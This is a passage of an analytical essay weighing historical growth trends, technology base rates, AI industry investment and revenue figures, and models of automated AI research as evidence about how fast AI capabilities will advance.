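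The date is much less certain. Measured in doublings of world output, industry has already lasted longer than either earlier mode. By that count, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting gives 2067 or 2075. When Hanson refitted the model with data only up to 1900, the date at which industry becomes dominant moved from 2020 to about 2060. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

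His model has since been partly tested. When x equals y, C grows at the average of the two modes' rates. In 2020, that would be about 5.7% a year, enough to double output in twelve and a half years. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, the latest doubling is actually taking more than 20 years, which means growth of less than 3.5% a year.

David Roodman's 2020 paper *Modeling the Human Trajectory* drops the separate modes and lets growth speed up continuously. Without the random shocks that he adds, the model is

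dY/dt = s·Y^(1+B)

Here Y is world output and s sets the overall pace. Growth is exponential if B is zero, and the growth rate rises with output if B is above zero. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46% and the next doubling takes 68% as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the following ones take about 14, 9 and 6 years. The doubling times add up to about 63 years, at which point output becomes infinite. With the shocks included, Roodman's median date for this was 2047. He takes the infinity as a sign that the economy is unstable, not as a literal forecast.

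The doubling times in *Hyperbolic growth* fit this pattern well until about 1975. From AD 1, successive doublings of world output took 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The next took 20 years, and the current one is taking even longer. If the doubling time had kept shrinking from 15 years at Roodman's rate, output would have become infinite around 2007. In an older and more notorious example, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population in 1960. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, but population growth peaked in the 1960s.

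Growth in rich countries shows even less sign of acceleration. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises work by the economist Charles Jones. He notes that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate, even though computing power became 100 million times more plentiful after the early 1970s. Jones explains this with "weak links". A process can go only as fast as its slowest essential part, so a huge improvement in one part may do little for the whole. In one of his illustrative calculations, AI that replaced all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by only 19%. Spread over twenty years, though, that would lift annual growth from 2% to almost 3%, a larger change than any of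 the earlier technologies produced.

The early data are also very poor. If the world's population rose from 200 million in AD 1 to 450 million in 1500, it doubled about every 1,300 years. If it started at 300 million instead, the doubling time was about 2,600 years, and the apparent acceleration since prehistory may vanish. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who had published a mathematical model of this history conceded that it was "not obvious that fancy math gives us more insight than hand-wavy verbal debate".

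The best reason to take accelerating growth seriously is that it has a plausible cause. For most of history, more people produced more ideas, which raised output, which fed more people. This loop weakened when richer families chose to have fewer children. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* suggests that machines able to replace human labour might strengthen it again, because a company can build more of them as fast as it can pay for them. The forecast therefore depends on whether AI can replace that labour, which the growth record before AI can't show.

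### Moore's law and the speed of aircraft

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It held for roughly half a century, and people who expect AI's trends to last often cite it. But in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that sustaining this doubling required 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Transistor density grew by about 35% a year throughout, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell by nearly 7% a year.

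Transistor counts grew exponentially at a steady rate, but the returns to research effort diminished steeply. Clock speeds almost stopped rising in the mid-2000s, although transistor counts kept doubling. Whether chip progress looked steady, slowing or nearly stopped therefore depended on the measure, and observers of AI now disagree for the same reason.

The comparison with chip research supports continued steady AI progress as long as developers can keep increasing their effort, but that effort has to grow much faster than chip research did. Chip research took 43 years to grow 18-fold, or about 7% a year. By Epoch's estimates, the cost of the largest AI training run rises about 3.4-fold a year, so it grows 18-fold in less than two and a half years. An industry can sustain 7% annual growth for decades, but growth of 240% a year will reach some limit much sooner.

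Aircraft speed is the usual example of a trend that met a limit. The record has stood since 1976, when a Lockheed SR-71 set it. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the record had been rising by 16 miles an hour each year until a jet called the Fairey Delta 2 broke it in 1956, and then rose by 129 miles an hour each year. The rate of increase therefore grew eightfold, yet the record stopped rising within twenty years. Acceleration in AI today wouldn't show that a plateau was far away.

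AI differs from aircraft in the demand for further improvement. Few customers would pay for faster aircraft once jets could cross the Atlantic in a morning. A model that makes fewer mistakes is worth more in almost every office, so AI developers have a stronger reason to fund the next method, if one exists.

### Winters and walls

One historical comparison for AI is its own past. Twice, enthusiasm about AI led to a collapse in funding, which researchers call an "AI winter". In 1973 a report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to end most of its support, and American military agencies had also cut back by the mid-1970s. In the 1980s companies bought "expert systems", programs that apply rules supplied by specialists. The market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, and American defence funding fell again.

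Two AI winters in 70 years means an average of one every 35 years, or a 25% chance that another begins in any given decade. Counting booms instead of years gives a much higher figure, since both earlier booms ended in a winter.

AI capabilities can keep improving during a winter, which is a loss of funding and confidence. Chess programs improved throughout the second winter, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. The earlier booms depended heavily on government grants and on products that disappointed buyers. AI companies now have large revenues from customers, although they spend even more.

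The other record is of claims that progress was about to stop. Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. Similar claims appeared in November 2024 and again after GPT-5 came out, but Epoch's index shows no general slowdown starting at any of these times. Marcus's essay was largely about reliability and reasoning, and he can fairly point to the errors that models still make.

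Failed predictions about AI are good evidence that the people who made them lacked a reliable method, but poor evidence about when progress will stop or when AGI will arrive. As long as progress continues, every earlier claim that it was about to hit a wall must have failed, and this would still be true the day before a real plateau. Predictions of imminent AGI have a similar problem. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Every such forecast whose date has passed has failed, and would have failed whether AGI was 5 years away or 500.

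### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to count the cases in which a technology suddenly leapt ahead of its trend, rather than rely on famous anecdotes. For each record, its researchers calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represented and subtracted the years that had actually passed. Suppose a machine's output has been rising by two units a year and stands at 600. If a new design reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly departed from it.

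A study of 38 historical trends found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress, but only 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events, including the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the development of nuclear weapons, which represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy per kilogram of explosive. At least one large, robust jump occurred in 32% of the trends.

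That third is an upper bound, because the researchers looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts (2019) says it chose them without a formal procedure. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counted "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Under the post's assumption that only a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the rate is 8%.

Such counts are hard to turn into a forecast for AI because the result depends on whether jumps are counted per year or per record. AI Impacts' survey found about one large, robust jump per thousand years of data in an average trend, which implies about a 1% chance in any decade. The same survey found that 1.4% of new records were such jumps. AI has around five new frontier records a year, or 50 in a decade, which would give about a 51% chance of at least one jump. The 1% estimate is low partly because the data include many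 centuries in which hardly anything changed.

The choice of measure and curve matters here as well. Nuclear weapons were an enormous leap in energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear leap in energy per dollar. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if that trend was exponential, and 11 to 13 years ahead if it was hyperbolic.

By this measure, AI has had no large jump. Neither the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 nor AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was ten years ahead of trend. Reasoning models brought a still smaller jump. The step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini was 0.35 units on the scale of Ho and colleagues, which is between nine months and just under two years ahead of trend, depending on which earlier slope one uses.

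A fast trend makes the test very hard to pass. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, a ten-year jump would multiply the time horizon by about 400,000, from one hour to 200 working years. AI could therefore change the world abruptly without registering in such a survey. The survey supports the modest conclusion that leaps of a century are uncommon even in technologies chosen in the search for them, so a forecast of one needs a specific reason.

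Changes in the rate of progress are more relevant to the present dispute. Besides the airspeed record, AI Impacts mentions three trends that sped up sharply after a new invention. After the printing press, the doubling time for book production fell from 104 years to 43. After a new class of superconductor appeared in 1987, the highest working temperature rose 14 times as fast. The land speed record rose about 90 times as fast once cars had jet engines. The survey wasn't designed to count such changes, so these examples give no base rate, but they show that a trend break like the one in 2024 is ordinary in the history of technology.

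### Which comparisons fit the record since 2024

| Class | Implied verdict | Similarity claimed | Strongest disanalogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors and other general-purpose technologies | Decades before large economic effects; no verdict on capability | Users must reorganise their work | AI reaches existing computers at once and may come to do the reorganising |
| Growth modes and accelerating growth | A sudden, enormous speed-up at an uncertain date | AI could restart the loop between output and ideas | The pattern has failed since the 1970s, and AI hasn't yet replaced human labour |
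| Moore's law | Steady exponential progress while effort rises | Rising inputs offset diminishing returns | AI's inputs grow far too fast to do so for decades |
| Airspeed records | Successive methods, then a plateau | Each method reaches a limit | Demand for better AI is much broader, and nobody knows its ceiling |
| AI winters | Disappointment and lost funding | Expectations run ahead of products | Today's companies have large revenues |
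| Failed claims of a wall | Progress continues | Sceptics again see a slowdown | The record would look the same just before a real plateau |
| Sudden jumps in technology | Century-sized leaps are uncommon | AI is one more technological trend | AI moves so fast that even a dramatic change would be a small jump |

None of these comparisons predicted the rate of progress since 2024. Moore's law and the failure of past claims that AI had hit a wall both suggested that growth would continue, but not how fast. Even AI's own long-run trend was too slow. GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and doubling that every 196 days gives just under two hours by November 2025, when METR measured more than five. Hanson's growth modes imply a speed-up of more than a hundredfold, which is too fast, and they describe economic output, whose growth rate has hardly changed.

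The printing press is the closest match to the recent speed-up in AI. Book production sped up about 2.4-fold, and Epoch found that AI progress became two to three times as fast with reasoning models. But the list of comparisons also includes speed-ups of 8-fold, 14-fold and 90-fold, so at least one was almost bound to fall near the AI figure, and nobody picked out printing before the result was known.

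## What investment and revenue show

Observers can't tell from the history of other technologies how fast AI will improve, so many look at investment and revenue. Spending on data centres buys the compute for the next models, which is a reason to expect further progress. Executives are spending this money because they expect customers to pay enough to cover the cost, but they may be wrong.

Rising capital spending is weak evidence for either side. Suppose companies would be 95% likely to increase spending if their bet on AI was sound, and 80% likely in a bubble. Someone who considered the two equally likely should, after seeing spending rise, move from 50% to only 54% confidence that the bet is sound. Sceptics can also read higher spending as a sign that each new gain costs more.

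### How much the largest firms spend

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports over $210 billion of capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta from July to September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That quarter's spending also equals 84% of the four companies' total for 2024, which implies they spent about $250 billion that year. Tom's Hardware cites a total of $410 billion for 2025, compiled by the Financial Times. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports Bank of America's upper estimate for 2027, which may cover more than these four companies.

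| Year | Capex | Increase in dollars | Increase in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $250 billion | – | – |
| 2025 | $410 billion | $160 billion | 64% |
| 2026 (companies' guidance) | $720–740 billion | about $320 billion | about 78% |
| 2027 (bank's upper estimate) | $1,163 billion | about $433 billion | about 59% |

Spending accelerated in 2026 on both scales. If the 2027 estimate is right, it will accelerate again in dollars but slow in percentage terms.

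The companies can barely pay for this investment from their own operations. In the first nine months of 2026 they spent $496.7 billion, while their operations brought in $498 billion, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier they had $144 billion left over. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that only Microsoft had cash left after capital spending in the third quarter. Amazon fell $33.5 billion short.

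A company may cut capex for reasons other than lost confidence. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 guidance by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering capacity.

### What a run rate measures

Anthropic calculates its annual revenue run rate by multiplying its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). The result was about $81 billion at the end of October. Usage-based billing supplied 80% of revenue in the first half of the year (Grandhi, 2026, *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*). If that share still held in October, the $81 billion represents about $5 billion of usage fees over 28 days and $1.35 billion of monthly subscriptions. Usage 10% higher in those 28 days would have raised the run rate by $6.5 billion. Revenue under standard accounting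 rules was $17 billion from July to September, equivalent to $68 billion a year.

The published figures vary in reliability. Willison (2026) collects Anthropic's announcements up to May, and InterCapital, an investment firm, supplies the figure for the end of 2024. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) relays Bloomberg's figure for July and an internal OpenAI message. Sherwood News reported OpenAI's 2025 figure, which the company's finance chief gave. The highest figure for OpenAI comes from a later Axios article, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026).

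| Company | Date | Run rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | $1 billion | Investment firm's series |
| Anthropic | End of 2025 | about $9 billion | Company statement |
| Anthropic | 6 April 2026 | over $30 billion | Company statement |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | over $47 billion | Company statement |
| Anthropic | End of July 2026 | over $65 billion | Press report, unnamed sources |
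| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | about $71 billion | Press calculation from the company's filing |
| Anthropic | 31 October 2026 | about $81 billion | Company filing, not independently verified |
| OpenAI | End of 2025 | over $20 billion | Company statement |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | over $40 billion | Press report of an internal message |
| OpenAI | Late September 2026 | near $70 billion | Press report, unnamed sources |

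The two companies may count revenue differently. OpenAI's last two figures may not be comparable either, because a rise from $40 billion to $70 billion in under seven weeks would mean growth of more than 70-fold a year. Up to August, OpenAI was growing about threefold a year, roughly as in 2025. If the September figure is right and measures the same thing, OpenAI has grown at a rate of about fivefold a year since January.

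### One company, six growth rates

Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $65 billion in seven months, a factor of 7.2. The equivalent yearly growth is a factor of about 30, which is 7.2 raised to the power of 12/7, the number of seven-month periods in a year.

| Period | Run rate | Growth in the period | Yearly pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion to $9 billion | 9-fold | 9-fold |
| January–July 2026 | $9 billion to $65 billion | 7.2-fold | 30-fold |
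| May–July 2026 | $47 billion to $65 billion | 1.4-fold | 4- to 6-fold |
| August–September 2026 | $65 billion to $71 billion | 1.1-fold | 1.7-fold |
| October 2026 | $71 billion to $81 billion | 1.1-fold | about 5-fold |
| January–October 2026 | $9 billion to $81 billion | 9-fold | 14-fold |

The pace for May to July is a range because Anthropic didn't say on which day in May it passed $47 billion.

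Whether Anthropic's growth accelerated depends on the periods compared. It was faster in the first ten months of 2026 than in 2025. Within 2026, it slowed sharply after July, but was faster in October than in August and September. Wiblin, who recorded his review in early July, correctly found a yearly pace of 85-fold over five and a half months and 116-fold over three, but both figures were out of date within weeks.

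The quarterly accounts are a better guide because each covers three full months. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*, citing CNBC, reports revenue growth of 132%, 144% and 47% in the first three quarters of 2026. Quarterly revenue rose by about $2.7 billion, $6.8 billion and $5.4 billion, so growth slowed in the third quarter in both percentage and dollar terms.

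The cause of the slowdown is less clear. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, and possibly a seasonal dip. He expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* points to companies starting to limit their engineers' spending on AI and to large customers steering staff towards their own tools. Price cuts explain only a little of the slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52% instead of 47%.

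Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is nearly saturated. October's rise is some evidence against this, but it is based on a single 28-day count of usage.

### Why the line can't reach the world economy

Wiblin calculates, though not as a forecast, that Anthropic's revenue would have equalled world GDP in early 2028 if its growth from December to May had continued. World GDP was $118 trillion last year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Starting from October's $81 billion, revenue would reach that level in August 2029 at the average pace of 2026, or in 2035 at the pace since July.

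Customers can only pay out of their own income, and the world economy grows by a few percent a year. A company whose sales double every few months must slow down long before its sales approach everyone else's income. Sales can keep growing that fast for long only if AI also makes the economy much larger, which is what people who cite the revenue trend are trying to establish.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that a limit is much closer than that. From the first quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, its revenue rose about 31-fold, from $376 million to $11.6 billion. Hindustan Times reports that compute spending fell from 251% of revenue to 48% over the same period. The rise in revenue is therefore the product of a roughly 5.9-fold increase in compute spending and a roughly 5.2-fold increase in revenue per dollar of compute, from $0.40 to $2.08.

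The second factor can't rise 5.2-fold again under present conditions, because compute would then cost only 9% of sales. By Grandhi's figures, serving paying customers costs about 15% of sales, before any research. Cheaper ways of running models would relax this limit, but competition tends to make companies pass such savings on to customers. Most further growth will have to come from buying more compute, which can't continue at anywhere near 30-fold a year.

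### Railways, optical fibre and software

Investors who fear a bubble often cite the British railway mania of the 1840s. The economic historians Gareth Campbell and John Turner found that railway shares roughly doubled in price between 1843 and 1845 and had lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Many investors lost their savings, but the network meanwhile grew from about 2,000 miles to about 6,000.

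The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s is a closer parallel. American companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on networks, and executives justified the spending by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.6-fold a year. Kerry Coffman and the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found in 1998 that traffic had grown about that fast only in 1995 and 1996, and had otherwise roughly doubled each year. The Nasdaq share index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and the network companies WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. Internet use kept growing throughout, as investors had expected, but they had extrapolated its growth rate from two exceptional years.

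Customers are already using the AI capacity that companies have built, whereas much of the fibre lay unused for years. Wiblin reports that the price of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose 50% between December and July. Some AI chips are still running at full capacity six to eight years after they were made. This is good evidence that companies haven't overbuilt so far, but the shortage could end when the data centres now under construction open.

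Part of the demand may also depend on the investment itself. Amazon and Alphabet put money into Anthropic, which spends some of it on their cloud services, and Ehsan notes that this makes it hard to tell how much of the demand would exist without the investment. Telecom equipment makers similarly lent money to the companies that bought their equipment. Chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than railway lines or fibre, so a crash in AI would leave less behind for later users.

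Fast-growing software companies are a different precedent. Figures from the investment firm ICONIQ suggest that once such a company's revenue passes $50 million, its growth rate falls by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. Anthropic began 2026 with a revenue run rate of $9 billion, growing about 800% a year. Three doublings would bring its run rate to $72 billion.

| Run rate | Growth a year if the rate falls by half at each doubling | Growth a year if it falls by a third |
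|---|---|---|
| $9 billion | 800% | 800% |
| $18 billion | 400% | 533% |
| $36 billion | 200% | 356% |
| $72 billion | 100% | 237% |

At these rates, Anthropic would have reached $72 billion between February and May 2027. It was almost there by the end of September 2026, five to eight months early. The software rule badly underestimated growth in the spring but describes the autumn quite well, because growth since July, about 140% a year, falls within the range in the bottom row.

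The usual reply is that AI revenue has no close precedent. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) quotes an analyst who has never seen a company grow so fast and become so dominant. Wiblin thinks AI's revenue growth is probably the fastest of any industry of its size. That seems right, and is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on software firms. But the lack of precedent makes every forecast less certain, including forecasts of continued rapid growth.

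### Few firms, large bills

AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than the number of firms that use AI. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose about sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026. The share of US businesses that told the Census Bureau they use AI in any business function rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok relayed in August 2026. The bureau's earlier question covered only the use of AI to produce goods or services, and about a tenth of businesses said yes in autumn 2025. The share jumped to about 18% within weeks when the bureau changed the question, but most of that jump came from the new wording.

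Suppose 18 of 100 firms each spend $1,000 a month on AI. Eight months later, 22 firms use it. Twenty of them spend $1,000 a month, and the other two spend $80,000 each because their programmers now run AI agents all day. Adoption has risen by four percentage points, but total monthly spending has risen tenfold, from $18,000 to $180,000. The survey counts each firm equally, so a bakery that drafts its menus with a chatbot has the same weight as a bank with thousands of programmers.

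Anthropic's customers fit this pattern. Grandhi reports that nearly 12,000 customers who each spend over $100,000 a year accounted for 74% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Total revenue grew about 12-fold over about the same period, so roughly three-quarters of it now comes from people or businesses that were already customers a year earlier. Second Thoughts explains that bills can grow this quickly because a programmer who runs many agents can use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year.

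Customers' profits have changed less than their use of AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

That flat share suggests that today's spending may not pay off quickly, but it is a crude measure. A firm that raised its profits by 1% last year and by 5% this year counts the same in both surveys. Costs also tend to come before benefits, as they did when factory owners installed electric motors. Wiblin argues that tens of billions of dollars in sales at least show that AI isn't useless, and he is right that companies rarely keep paying this much for something that doesn't help them. But McKinsey's figures suggest that many of them can't yet find the benefit in their accounts.

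### Share prices, spending and capabilities

People who talk about an AI bubble often treat three separate claims as one: that AI shares are overpriced, that spending on AI will slow, and that AI capabilities will slow.

Whether shares are overpriced depends on what buyers pay for future profits. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) projected that Anthropic's revenue next year would be $82 billion if the third-quarter slowdown continued, and $193 billion if revenue grew at the slowest of eight rates measured from the company's accounts. Investors buying at a $2 trillion valuation would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year over a decade in the first case, less than a government bond would pay, and 11.4% to 13.9% in the second. Anthropic's revenue run rate had already almost reached $82 billion in October. Investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November.

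Share prices also move for reasons that have little to do with the pace of AI. The four big spenders lost about $900 billion in market value in one day after their October results. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) attributes part of Alphabet's fall to slower growth in search revenue, because people read Gemini's answers instead of clicking on links. Investors who sold for that reason were worried that AI was good enough to hurt Google's search business. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that, three weeks later, Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day while American share indexes fell to seven-month lows.

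A fall in share prices can slow spending by making it harder to raise money, but existing contracts delay the effect. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $901 billion. About $71 billion of that falls in the year to September 2027 and a further $381 billion by the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's current run rate would cover the first year's commitments but not the later ones, so its revenue has to keep growing for it to honour its contracts.

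Computing capacity would keep growing even if capex stopped growing, because each year's spending adds to what is already built. From 2024 to 2026 the four largest firms will have spent about $1.4 trillion. Another year at 2026's level would add 53% to that total, and a second would add 34% to the new total, ignoring retired chips and improvements in new ones. Progress in capability would probably still slow after a delay, because past gains have relied on much faster growth in compute.

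Revenue is poor evidence of how fast AI capabilities are improving, though the AI Futures Project uses it as one input to its forecasts. Sales can jump after a small gain in reliability, as they did after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Growth can also slow while capabilities keep rising. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47% in the quarter GPT-6 Astra came out, with a reported time horizon well above those of earlier models.

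Revenue and investment depend more on AI progress than progress depends on them. Grandhi reports that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so customers mostly pay for the newest capabilities. If progress stalled, rivals would catch up and prices would fall, which would hurt share prices and weaken the case for further spending. Second Thoughts suggests that slower revenue growth could weaken the cycle in which success attracts investment and talent, but predicts that capabilities will keep advancing because so many companies are competing and algorithms keep improving.

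## Whether automated AI research will change the trend

Trend lines, base rates and historical comparisons all describe progress that depended on human researchers. If AI systems take over their work, the pace will no longer depend on how many skilled people a company can hire, so past rates may not hold. Some forecasters therefore distrust both ten-year straight-line extrapolations and predictions of a plateau. Extrapolating from the latest speed-up is no more reliable, because part of it may come from automating research tasks, and a company can automate each task only once.

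### A loop with diminishing returns

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the basic model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They suppose that AI can do every task in AI research and the number of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, who then improve the software further. If this loop outpaces the growing difficulty of finding improvements, progress keeps accelerating, which they call a software intelligence explosion.

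In the simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need 4.5 months, so progress continues but slows down.

If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. These times add up to eight months, by which point efficiency in the model is infinite. In reality, physical limits would stop the process earlier.

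In general, let S be the capacity of the software and R the total research ever done on it. The model assumes that S is proportional to Rʳ, so each doubling of R brings r doublings of S. Each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are working on it. Therefore

time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

For this ratio to be below 1 and growth to speed up by itself, r must be above 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

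| r | Each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in days | Software after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% longer | 30, 60, 120, 240 | 13 times as good |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 30, 40, 54, 73 | 47 times as good |
| 1 | The same | 30, 30, 30, 30 | about 4,600 times as good |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 30, 21, 15, 11 | infinite by day 102 |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 30, 19, 12, 7.5 | infinite by day 81 |

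Even when r is 0.7 and growth slows, software improves about 30-fold in ten months. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly as fast as the best AI systems improve now from better software and more hardware combined.

Much of that speed comes from the 30-day starting point, which doesn't depend on r. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months. They guess that the doubling time would fall to a month or two once AI had replaced human researchers, because the chips that train a frontier model can run a huge number of copies of it. So automation could still bring a large speed-up if r is below 1, but the speed-up would fade if nothing else changed.

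The first automated AI researchers might also be very inefficient. If each copy needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

### Estimating r

Eth and Davidson estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, the median efficiency gain on large problems has been about 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates has grown by about 7% a year. That gives an r of about 4, though they advise taking this figure with "an especially large grain of salt".

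Eth and Davidson have better data for image recognition, where Epoch's estimate of r is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They then allow for methods that add to the gains from better training, and for new abilities that efficiency figures miss, each of which might double r. Their best guess for r is between 1 and 4.

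Eth and Davidson cut this to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while researchers also had growing computing power. These adjustments rest largely on judgement, and each is large enough to move the answer across the threshold. The image-recognition figure also measures how efficiently models are trained, while the loop depends on how efficiently AI researchers can be run. Eth and Davidson still think an explosion is "at least decently likely" under their assumptions, but their range is compatible with either outcome.

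### Experiments, training runs and harder problems

Automated AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for their own computation. Suppose research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so that doubling only one of them multiplies output by √2. With a fixed number of chips, r would have to exceed 2 for growth to speed up by itself, and an r of 1.4 would behave like 0.7 in the table.

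Eth and Davidson reply that better software lets each experiment use less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also replace some large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But in the past, every increase in computing power let researchers try ideas that only work at the new scale. With fixed hardware, these easy discoveries would run out. Compute will probably keep growing, though more slowly than before, so assuming fixed hardware is somewhat pessimistic.

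Training a frontier model also takes time, often several months. Researchers can shorten it by giving up some capability. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, they could finish in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find and that a process can't go faster than its slowest part. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because diminishing returns rule out an explosion only if they are steep enough to push r below 1. Even the figures for Moore's law, with transistor density growing by about 35% a year and research effort by about 7%, imply an r of between 4 and 5.

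The slowest part of the research process is a more serious problem because it limits the speed of the whole. If AI does a share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole process becomes 1/(1 − share) times as fast. Automating half of the work doubles the pace, automating 80% makes it five times as fast, and automating 95% makes it 20 times as fast, so automating the last few tasks adds more speed than automating all the earlier ones.

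Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, thinks those tasks will take a long time to automate. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he describes machine learning research as poking around in data, building intuitions and launching risky training runs on a hunch. While building the model Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of artificial examples about following instructions also improved mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily improving a score. He also doubts that companies short of chips will let AI systems doing research freely use billions of dollars' worth of them.

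A reply in the comments points out that *AI 2027* already allows for much of this. In that scenario, superhuman programmers make AI research only about five times as fast, and people working without AI would need roughly another five years to fully automate research. The commenter would lower the fivefold gain to about threefold. Both sides agree that automating coding isn't enough, but disagree about how long it will take to automate research judgement.

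Later events have weakened one of Lambert's supporting arguments. In 2025, he cited a popular question about why models trained on so much human knowledge hadn't made any discoveries. By late November 2026, Zvi had reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. However, a computer can check a proof much more easily than a hunch about training data.

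### What the laboratories report

Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* reports that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude's share of the company's code rose from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. This figure counts lines of code, whether they belong to a crucial experiment or a routine test, and does not measure the work of deciding what to build.

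Anthropic also says that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, infers from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what the company's researchers produce. Suppose coding once took half of their time and every project needs a fixed ratio of code to other work. Then even instant coding could only double the number of projects and the amount of code. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that researchers can partly substitute code for other work. If code and other work contribute equally to research and substitute for each other as labour and compute do in the earlier example, eight times as much code yields about 2.8 times as much research.

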